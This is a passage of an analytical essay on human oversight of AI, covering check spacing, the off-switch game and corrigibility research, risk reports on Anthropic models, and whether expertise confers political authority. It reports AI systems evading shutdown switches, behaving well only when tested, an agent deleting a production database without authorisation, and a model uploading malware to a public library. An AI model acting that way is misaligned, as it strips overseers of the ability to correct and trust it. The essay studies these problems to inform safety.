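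Simon proposed that people instead "satisfice", which means that they look for an option that is good enough. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, summarise his basic procedure in three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level, the minimum that an option must reach.
2. Search until an option reaches it, and take that option.
3. If none does so within a fixed period, change the level and go on searching.

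Artinger and Gigerenzer found that virtually all the dealers in an online used-car market started with a high price and cut it at regular intervals until the car sold. People can also set a separate acceptable level for each feature. Someone looking for a flat may insist on two bedrooms and a maximum rent without deciding how much rent a bedroom is worth. This is useful when options do not rank on a single scale.

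When people know the probabilities, calculating the best stopping rule usually works better than satisficing (accepting the first option that meets a set threshold). The best rule is often a threshold too. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies such a rule to language models. The model keeps generating answers until one scores so well that the expected improvement from another would not justify the extra computation. When people cannot list the possible outcomes, satisficing can do better than more elaborate methods.

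More capable AI may therefore weaken Simon's objection by estimating returns that people cannot. It would not remove the need for a standard, because an aspiration level is itself a standard. Simon noted that these levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. Few people would mind if a program lowered the asking price of a car after a month without a buyer. But if a system found no drug dose with an acceptable risk of side effects and raised the acceptable risk so that it could finish, it would be changing the goal.

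### How far apart to place checks

On a long task, people also have to decide when to check unfinished work. Li and colleagues calculate the longest run of steps that a system should take between checks. If each step is correct with probability *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then all the steps in a run of length *L* are correct with probability *p*^*L*. Suppose the principal wants this probability to be at least τ. The longest run that meets the target is

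*L*\* = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down.

If the target is at least a 0.5 chance that every step is right, a system that gets 95% of steps right may take 13 steps between checks, because 0.95^13 is about 0.51 and 0.95^14 is about 0.49. The number of steps rises quickly with reliability, but it also depends on the target.

| Reliability of each step | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 | Target 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
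| 95% | 13 steps | 2 steps | 0 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |

A result of 0 means that even a single step falls short of the target. Greater capability raises *p*, so checks can be further apart, but the principal still has to choose τ based on how much risk is acceptable for the task.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The run starts from a correct state.
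- Each step is at least as reliable as *p*, however late it comes in the run. The steps need not be independent.
- A step is a complete unit of work, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Any mistakes the agent corrects within the cycle do not count against it.
- A step counts as correct only if it has caused no irreversible harm.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how reliability changes during a run. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but by step 15 even the best of these had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Models made more errors when the record of their earlier steps contained errors, although models that reasoned at length before answering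 largely avoided this. The formula allows for this effect, because *p* applies only when the earlier steps were correct. But accuracy also fell late in a run when the record was free of errors, so a value of *p* measured on short runs may be too high for long ones.

Results from many different tasks do not reveal *p* either. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human. He later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that the apparent fall could come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports such a mixture in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours,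 an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The average over those tasks is a poor guide to any one of them, so developers need to run the same task repeatedly.

Small errors in measuring *p* matter most for very reliable systems. If a system's true reliability is 99.8% instead of 99.9%, the longest run for a target of 0.5 drops from 692 steps to 346. High reliability is also hard to measure. METR does not report the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time, partly because measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

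### Why the total risk still grows

The target applies to each run between checks, not to the whole task. Suppose the checker corrects 99% of the runs that contain errors and never spoils correct work. With 13 steps between checks, each step 95% reliable, the probability that an error survives any given check is at most about 0.5%. A task of 100 steps needs eight checks, and the probability that at least one of them leaves an error is at most 3.8%. For 1,000 steps and 77 checks, it is at most about 31%. Each check is another chance for the checker to miss an error, so this probability grows with the length of the task even if the spacing stays the same. To keep it below 4% over 1,000 steps, the checker could miss only about one faulty run in 1,000.

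The corresponding limit for a single check at the end of the 100 steps is only 1%, but that figure depends on the checker being able to correct 100 steps of work as reliably as 13. It also leaves out the time spent redoing work that went wrong early on. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the total time people spend confirming, finding errors, correcting them and redoing work. In a test with 48 people supervising AI agents, tasks took 13.54% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. Checks can also be too frequent. In an earlier interview study by the same researchers, one participant would rather have done a task unaided than check every step.

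When checks are evenly spaced, their timing does not depend on what each step does. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database without authorisation, during a period when nobody was supposed to change the code. A check two steps later would have found the error but could not have prevented the deletion. Li and colleagues therefore recommend extra checks before serious irreversible actions, and automatic safeguards where harm would come too fast for a person to respond.

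The stopping rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a check costs $5 and the next step has a 1% chance of being wrong. If a mistake would cost $100 to fix, the check saves $1 on average and is not worth making. If the mistake would destroy records worth $1 million, the check saves $10,000 on average, provided it comes before the step and catches the mistake.

### Whether a system that knows the stakes can decide when to stop

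One could object that a system can do these calculations itself. If a principal tells it that a flaw would cost $100,000 and each round costs $60, it can work out that it should stop after ten rounds. Deciding when to stop would then be part of setting the goal, and people would have no further judgment to make.

AI systems already decide when enough has been done. In *TUMIX* (2025), several AI agents revise their answers in rounds, and from the second round on, a language model decides whether another round is worthwhile. This worked better than the other stopping methods the researchers tried, such as waiting for the majority answer to settle. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) treats the length of a language model test as a problem of allocating resources, and recommends that testers stop "where precision is adequate". Somebody has to say how much precision is adequate, but a program can then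 determine when the test has reached that level.

The objection is right about tasks whose stakes are known and stay the same. Those tasks need human judgment about stopping only to supply a standard, which the source-of-standards argument already covers. The objection fails when the work changes what the principal wants. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a system to find the cheapest coffee supplier, and it discovers that the cheapest ones buy from farms that employ children. She had never considered this, and now wants a supplier that avoids such farms, even at a higher price. A search that was nearly finished now has most of its work ahead. Tuisov's model cannot represent her change of mind, because findings in the model change beliefs about the world but not what counts as a loss.

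A well-designed system might foresee that she would care about child labour, and could weigh the expected benefit of asking her against the drawbacks. It could then decide well when to ask, but the revision would still be hers to make. People often leave instructions incomplete on purpose so that they can make such choices later. Simon explained employment contracts this way. An employer hires a secretary before knowing which letters will need typing, and decides once the need arises. An employer who gave complete instructions at the start would lose the advantage of deciding later, with more information.

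The objection also fails when the system hasn't been told what a mistake would cost, and someone who asks it to check a contract seldom says. In the product example, suppose the system assumes that a flaw would cost $1,000 when it would cost $100,000. It would then stop after 3 rounds instead of 10, which saves $420 but adds about $9,900 to the expected loss. Assuming $100,000 when the true figure is $1,000 wastes only about $320. A system that thought the two figures equally likely should therefore do 9 rounds if it cannot ask. Knowing the true figure would save about $140 on average, so the system should ask if the interruption costs less than that.

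The system might also estimate the figure from the contract or the principal's past decisions, and its guess may often be good enough. But a guess about the stakes can decide how much risk people bear when nobody has accepted that risk. Zhou and colleagues interviewed one participant whose agent had finished with a result far from what the participant wanted. The participant said an earlier pause might have been a chance to clarify the request.

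Even a stated figure may cover only the principal's own losses. If a flaw would cost a company $1,000 and its customers $100,000, a system that counts only the company's loss will stop after three rounds.

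## Whether a more capable machine should let people stop it

A system that can judge when its own work is finished may still have a reason to resist when someone else tries to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, quote a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That is difficult because nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

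AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) lists four requirements from earlier work: the system should shut down on command, not prevent people from giving the command, not press its own shutdown button, and build other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds that the system should pursue its objectives effectively while it is running. A machine that switched itself off immediately would do no harm, but it would also be of no use to anyone.

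### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the problem as a game between a person and a machine that tries to do what is best for her. The machine is considering an action worth *U* to her, where *U* is negative if the action would harm her. She knows *U*, but the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, for example after disabling its off switch. On average this is worth E[*U*], the mean of the possible values of *U* weighted by their probabilities.
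- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, by telling her what it plans to do and waiting. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A faultless person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so deferring to her has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)]. Because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, deferring to her is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better than both whenever the machine thinks the action could either help or harm.

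Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting yields an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A faultless person would stop the action whenever it was harmful, so deferring to that person yields an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The machine gains by waiting because her decision gives it information. If lightning cut the power at random, the machine would never do better by waiting to see whether it struck than by acting on its own best guess. A machine that treats a person's use of the switch as equally uninformative has no reason to leave the switch working.

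### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields 8(1 − ε) − 4ε, or 8 − 12ε, which is more than the 4 from acting only if ε is below one third. If the chance of harm falls to 1%, acting yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1ε, so deferring is better only if she errs in under about 2% of cases.

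In general, if the action does harm *l* with probability *p* and otherwise brings a gain *g*, deferring is better than acting when

ε < *pl* / (*pl* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

| Chance of harm | Size of harm | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring beats acting if the person errs in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 8 | 33% of cases |
| 1% | 20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of cases |
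| 0.1% | 20 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% of cases |
| 1% | 500 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 34% of cases |

The calculation is similar to the one for a human reviewing an accurate system, except that here the machine does it and decides whether to ask. In this model, the machine has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of what people want. The last row shows an exception, where a 1% chance of a very large harm justifies as much deference as a 20% chance of a small one.

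Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which the person errs more often when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the machine's next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value to her rises, and *C* is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of learning from her decision, and the second is the loss from her overruling the machine if she did so at random. As σ² shrinks towards zero, the benefit disappears but the loss remains. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

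Designers could try to preserve deference by making a machine less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a fallible person who sends the machine information about her preferences. It supports the basic result that the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

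Even a machine that is uncertain what people want may not defer to them if it can find out another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might disable its off switch, learn the answer elsewhere and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated doubt and a person whose decisions are informative. A more capable machine is likely to have more of these sources, such as records of what people have bought, written and complained about.

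### Obedience and inferred wishes

The off-switch game involves one action, but Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a machine that receives a series of orders and learns from them what a person wants. They proved that a machine acting on its best estimate of her preferences does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and does better if she sometimes gives the wrong one. As the machine learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

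The proof assumes that the machine has a correct model of what people might care about. Suppose a travel program considers price and journey time but not comfort. If a customer orders a slow, expensive train because the seats are good, no preference the program can represent explains her order, so it treats the order as a mistake. In simulations, machines whose models left out such features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than machines that simply obeyed. Machines whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than machines that simply obeyed.

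Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the machine obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) and calculates how often it would have obeyed if it had relied on its own estimate of what the person wants. If it would rarely have obeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience in the meantime.

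### When the machine's goal contains an error

Carey objected that these results give the least protection when the machine's design is faulty, which is when people most need an off switch. In his example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the machine's goal. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it always chooses that action.

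In 5% of all cases, the machine is faulty and the risky action is harmful. Averaged over all cases, the person loses 2.5 from this harm, and she cannot make up the loss because no outcome is worth more than 2 to her. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine takes her command to stop as information about a goal with the wrong sign and carries on.

If designers instead program the machine to shut down whenever she tells it to, she can order the safe action and then shut the machine down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 to her on average. But the loss returns if the machine can find a route that avoids the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly. If the rewards for shutting down and continuing are exactly equal, a trivial benefit, such as using the switch's parts for something else, can make the machine avoid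 the switch.

Carey accepts that the original theorem holds when the machine's beliefs and goal are free of errors, but argues that people cannot expect to get all of them right. He would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified component rather than on the correctness of the whole machine. People would have less to check, but the component would still have to work on a machine that could look for ways around it.

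### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption. In one example, a machine is about to run a program that deletes files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system her computer has, and only the machine knows which version the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

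| | Program for old version | Program for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has new version | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best to refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the machine runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. The best joint plan therefore has the machine act without asking her half the time, even though it shares her aims and she makes no errors.

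Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information, giving the machine less, or letting them communicate in a limited way can make the machine defer less.

A machine that could pass on all its information would avoid the problem. If it told the person which program it had, always asking would be worth 2, more than the plan that bypasses her. But a machine much more capable than she is may know things she cannot absorb in the time available. She would then be approving actions she did not understand, so waiting for her approval might preserve her authority in name only.

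### Building in deference without doubt

Some recent work tries to make machines defer to people however sure they are of people's preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a machine separate rewards for safety, including one for keeping a working off switch, and ranks them above its reward for the task, so no gain on the task can compensate for disabling the switch. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences, and examines where people should use their limited time for oversight.

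*The Veto Variable* describes a different approach, which it attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown might produce lasting corrigibility without anyone having to express it as a formula.

These approaches would answer the objection that deference fades as a machine becomes surer of itself. But a proof about a machine with certain rewards does not show that a particular trained system has them. A system that defers during training may have learned to value deference, or to defer only when it expects people to check.

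### The verification argument

Off-switch games ask what a machine should do, given its goal and its beliefs. The verification argument instead asks what people should do when they cannot tell which goal it has. Its premises are:

- A capable system may have aims that its principal did not intend and would reject.
- People cannot yet confirm whether a particular system has such aims.
- A system with bad aims that nobody can stop could do far more harm than people would do by sometimes stopping a system with good ones.

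It follows that people should keep the ability to stop and correct capable systems until they can check those systems' aims. The argument doesn't require the systems to be unsure of anything.

Suppose that human control makes a system with good aims slightly less useful and a system with bad aims much less dangerous:

| System's aims | Value if people can stop it | Value if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
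| Good | 90 | 100 |
| Bad | −100 | −10,000 |

With these figures, keeping control is worthwhile if the chance that the system has bad aims is more than about one in 1,000. The system's confidence in its own aims does not change this result unless people have reason to treat that confidence as evidence, and a system with bad aims might express the same confidence.

One could object that a machine with good aims would then have to accept a loss for no good reason, since it knows that it is safe. An honest bank clerk faces a similar situation when two people must sign before anyone opens the vault. She can be certain that she would never steal and still support the rule, because the bank cannot see her honesty, and a rule that exempted everyone who felt sure of their own honesty would exempt thieves too.

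A stronger objection is that the people who can stop the machine may have bad aims. An official might stop a system because it was exposing his corruption. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that stopping usually prevents harm, so the benefit of control would be smaller if those in charge misused it. The argument for control therefore supports control by people whom others can watch and replace, but it gives no reason to trust whoever owns the machine.

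### Evidence from Anthropic's risk report

The premise that people cannot yet confirm a system's aims is a claim about present methods. One of the most detailed attempts to confirm a system's aims is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5, the company's most advanced model at the time, and an unreleased model. The report argues that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the company trained the covered models, and tests of their behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

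Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company withheld from the public version, they came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

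Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review directly supports the verification argument by distinguishing systems that are safe because they cannot do much harm from systems that people have shown to be trustworthy. The first kind of safety weakens as systems improve. The review did not find that the models had bad aims.

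It may already be weakening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

### The reasons in Claude's constitution

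Anthropic also tries to train its models to accept oversight. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced the January version, says that the constitution's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI. Its main reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it. People need to be able to notice and correct these flaws before they do serious damage.

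Claude can accept oversight in this sense and still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, and say why, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid correction. When this restraint conflicts with Claude's wider ethical judgment, the constitution generally puts the restraint first. Anthropic justifies this ranking as insurance rather than by claiming that oversight matters more than being good. Its reasoning is that if training has failed to give a model good values, people may still be able to repair the failure if the model accepts correction.

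In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to defer to people who want to stop it even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, so its deference would not weaken with growing certainty, unlike the machine's in the off-switch game. Anthropic accepts that resisting people may sometimes be the better choice, but thinks the loss is worth bearing because people still can't understand or verify well what motivates an AI system.

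These reasons are explicitly about the present period. Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows, although it treats giving AI power that people could never take back as a much more serious step. Milli and colleagues' advice to err towards obedience "in the meantime" was also temporary. But the constitution does not let Claude decide that the period has ended. If it did, a model with mistaken values could exempt itself by judging those values to be sound.

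A written commitment is not evidence that a model has adopted it. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 wrongly concluded it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, where somebody caught it within an hour. Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, said he would not claim that Claude follows the constitution all the time. Microsoft's code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, includes the simpler rule that a model should let a user turn it off. Microsoft also has to find out whether its models will follow that rule when it matters.

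### What would end the need for human control

According to the verification argument, people could give up control once they had enough evidence of a system's aims. The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a new system has bad aims, and they have a test that every good system passes and that catches 90% of bad ones. If the system passes, that chance falls to about 0.5%, still five times the limit of one in 1,000 in the earlier example. The test would have to catch about 98% of bad systems to justify giving up control.

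People would also need to know how often the test misses bad aims. Researchers can train systems to have bad aims and count how many the test catches, but those that arise by accident may be harder to find. A system that recognises the test may also behave well only while it lasts. A convincing method would therefore have to work on systems that can recognise the test, and find bad aims that its developers had not planted.

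The need for human control would probably end at different times for different tasks. If a system with bad aims could cause a loss of only 200 rather than 10,000, and human control would still limit the loss to 100, control would be worthwhile only if the chance of bad aims exceeded about 9%. People might reasonably let such a system run without a stop button long before they allowed the same for a system that managed a power grid.

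The argument also does not require that a human always control the off switch. A machine whose aims people had confirmed could watch another machine and stop it faster than any person could. People would then have to verify the watching machine instead of the one being watched, but the watching machine might be simpler and easier to inspect.

Tests of a system's present aims would not be enough to justify handing it control irrevocably. People would also need good evidence that its aims would stay the same as it learned, and that any successors it built would share them. Without that evidence, people have reason to keep a working off switch even for a system that has passed every test, because a later version might not pass. This holds as long as the drawbacks of keeping the switch are small.

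## Why making better decisions does not confer the right to decide

Suppose people had confirmed a system's aims beyond serious doubt, and it governed better than any parliament by standards almost everyone accepts. The accuracy and verification arguments would then give no reason to keep decisions with people. The right-to-decide argument would still give one. For collective decisions, such as those about taxes, laws and wars, it runs as follows:

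- A collective decision binds everyone in a community, including those who disagree with it.
- Whoever makes such a decision needs a right to make it, and a record of good decisions does not create that right.
- The right belongs to the people whom the decision binds, and they hold it as equals.
- An AI system can therefore govern only with authority that those people have given it and can take back.

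Defenders of collective self-government cannot simply extend the argument that a patient has the right to decide what happens to her own body. A tax rate does not belong to anyone in that way, and if a citizen chose her own rate, her neighbours would have to make up the difference.

### Estlund's objection to rule by experts

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), calls government by those who know best "epistocracy". According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he thinks the case for it usually rests on three claims:

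- Truth: at least some political questions have correct answers.
- Knowledge: some citizens know more of these answers than others, or find them more reliably.
- Authority: greater knowledge justifies giving those citizens political authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the claims about truth and knowledge, and even supposes that the experts would do what they thought best for everyone, but he rejects the claim about authority. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone who argues that he should rule because he is right about what the law should be has left out a premise, a mistake Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy.

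He means this as a real question. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he accepts that a majority bosses people just as a panel of economists would, and that some bosses are legitimate. Consent could make someone a legitimate boss, but he notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most people have never consented to the government that rules them.

Estlund's argument that expertise cannot justify authority has four steps:

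1. Political authority must be justifiable to the people under it on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject.
2. An objection can be reasonable even if it is mistaken, as long as it is not crazy or vicious.
3. People can reasonably suspect that any proposed group of experts has a bias that outweighs its extra wisdom.
4. The experts' wisdom therefore cannot justify their authority, even if they really are wiser.

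Estlund's test case is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. The educated may be disproportionately rich, white or male, and share the biases of those groups. A government could give the extra votes only to a sample of the educated that matched the population in race, class and sex. But the sample might still include more racists than average, which would be hard to test for, or have some flaw that nobody had thought of. Given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, Estlund finds this worry reasonable, which in his view is enough to defeat the justification for extra votes.

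Estlund was writing about voters, but people could also worry that an AI system's training data or developer may have given it a political slant. Engineers can test a system far more thoroughly than anyone can test a group of graduates, for example by giving it a million invented cases in pairs that differ only in the person's race. If the evidence became so good that no reasonable person could doubt the system, Estlund's objection would no longer apply, although his slogan suggests a more permanent one.

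Aristotle allowed a similar exception. He objected to rule by the wisest few because they would make even better decisions if they deliberated with others. But he accepted that if one person were so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would do more harm than good, that person ought to rule. A superintelligent system might fit that description.

Other philosophers think Estlund's argument rules out too much or too little. Mulligan argues that it would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. A reasonable citizen can doubt, for example, that an ignorant majority should rule. Estlund partly concedes this, since he says his argument also blocks any defence of equal votes that appeals to one group's special insight. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, replies that the argument does not block every form of expert rule. According to Bet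 On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational citizens should not have the vote. But even if he is right, taking the vote from some people does not give authority to a machine.

### Raz's test for legitimate authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a premise that could connect expertise to authority. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its main conditions:

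- Normal justification: people act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them if they let the authority's directives guide them than if they do not.
- Dependence: the authority bases its directives on those same reasons.
- Independence: on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) describes a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well does better by following the rule than by deciding for herself, because the board is better placed to judge what running it well requires. The rule replaces her own calculation. She does not weigh it against her other reasons, as she would weigh advice, because the board has already weighed them.

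None of these conditions requires the authority to be human. If an AI system met them, that would answer Estlund's question, because obeying the system would help people do better what they already had reason to do. This makes Raz's theory the strongest philosophical case for AI authority.

### A tax-setting AI

Suppose a town of 10,000 households needs £8 million a year for schools and roads, and everyone agrees that each household should pay according to its means. If households worked out their own shares, the town might collect only £5 million, because people would misjudge the costs and what their neighbours were paying. An AI system sends out bills that closely match each household's means and raise the full £8 million. People who pay these bills come closer to contributing what they already had reason to contribute, so the system meets the normal justification condition.

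A town council could also meet this condition. But Kirby says Raz's conditions are meant to ensure that authority is justified only when it is the best means of acting on one's reasons. On that reading, the system has a better claim to authority than the council if the system's bills are more accurate.

The independence condition limits this claim. Placani notes that a club member who does not care about water toys loses nothing important by letting the board decide, but that the condition may fail if the decision is an important exercise of her autonomy. Similarly, few citizens care whether they themselves decide when tax bills are due or how quickly a firm may write off the cost of a van. They may care much more about deciding how much of a fortune children can inherit, or whether childless people should subsidise parents. A system could therefore have authority over the first kind of question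 but not the second.

But Raz's condition concerns a person deciding for herself, and no citizen decides her country's inheritance tax alone. In a large democracy her vote almost never changes the result, so she would lose very little personal control if a system replaced parliament. To limit the system's authority, a defender has to add that a community can decide for itself, and that taking part as an equal matters even when one vote makes no difference. These claims are plausible, but they go beyond Raz's condition. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democracy's authority is legitimate. Raz's *The Problem of Authority* (2006) also discusses the criticism that his theory overlooks a special bond between rulers and ruled that political authority requires.

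The limit is not sharp either. Placani argues that people may be unable to compare the value of acting on the right reasons with the value of deciding for themselves. A citizen might find a slightly fairer tax neither better nor worse than a vote on the tax, much as Chang's student could not rank law and philosophy.

Citizens must also be able to tell that the system meets the conditions. Kirby quotes Raz's 2006 statement that "to exist authorities must be knowable", but also finds passages in Raz's work that suggest otherwise. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people governed by a superintelligence might be unable to judge its record. This seems too pessimistic about some parts of the record, since a town can compare forecast revenue with actual revenue without understanding the model. It is harder to find out what would have happened under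 the council, and checking whether the bills were fair requires a standard of fairness.

Having several systems to choose from creates a further difficulty. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* sets out an argument that citizens may have reason to follow different experts, in which case no expert has authority over everyone. If a trade union and a bank each offered a tax-setting system with an excellent record, residents could reasonably disagree about which to obey, and the town would still need a way to choose between them.

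### Rule by algorithms that people cannot follow

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and shape how people can take part. He sets aside the worry that such systems collect data secretly, and concentrates on their opacity, meaning that people may not be able to understand how they reach their results. His argument is:

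1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks it is not enough for citizens to know that a system for detecting tax evasion picks out likely evaders. If a government is to use force against people and still respect them as equals, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors that the system relies on, though not every technical detail. He also thinks that requiring human review would not solve the problem, because citizens and courts would need specialists to explain the system to them, and would then be ruled by experts instead of by an algorithm.

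Danaher wants people to weigh the benefits of these systems against the loss of understanding and participation, and he does not conclude that governments should scrap them. An algorithm may find patterns that an understaffed tax agency misses, and a well-designed one might treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do.

The premise about understanding is open to challenge, since most citizens could not explain how a central bank sets interest rates. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only through the violations of people's rights that it causes. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, instead requires that reasonably competent members of a community be able to determine that power is being exercised legitimately and with proper authority.

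Lazar's requirement would allow some opaque systems. A legislature could use a model that nobody fully understands to propose tax rates, then debate the rates and publish them in a table that anyone can apply to their own income. A system that calculated a separate bill for each household from thousands of undisclosed factors would fail the requirement, because a resident could not tell whether it had treated her like her neighbour. Even if her bill was correct, it would look arbitrary. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) identifies this problem in systems that cannot give comprehensible justifications.

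### Judges who could stand trial

A defendant may fully understand a sentence and still object to who imposed it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judges without relying on accuracy. They expect the argument that people catch disastrous machine errors to "wear thin" as technology improves. They argue instead that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be vulnerable to decisions of the same kind. A juror who convicts someone could later be a defendant, but a machine that sentences people to prison cannot be imprisoned itself.

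This requirement does not depend on the judge being human. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once the legal system also has robot defendants. The requirement also extends to taxation, since a tax-setting system, unlike legislators, does not pay the taxes it sets.

One could object that role reversal is valuable only because it encourages qualities such as care and fairness. Human judges may need to imagine themselves on trial before they take enough care. If designers could make a machine careful and fair by other means, it would not need to be at risk of prison.

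Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. The second claim is too strong if mercy means a lighter sentence, because a program could reduce sentences for the same reasons that persuade a merciful judge. It is more plausible if mercy means sparing someone while knowing that you might have done the same. But some defendants would still prefer two years in prison from a machine to four from a person.

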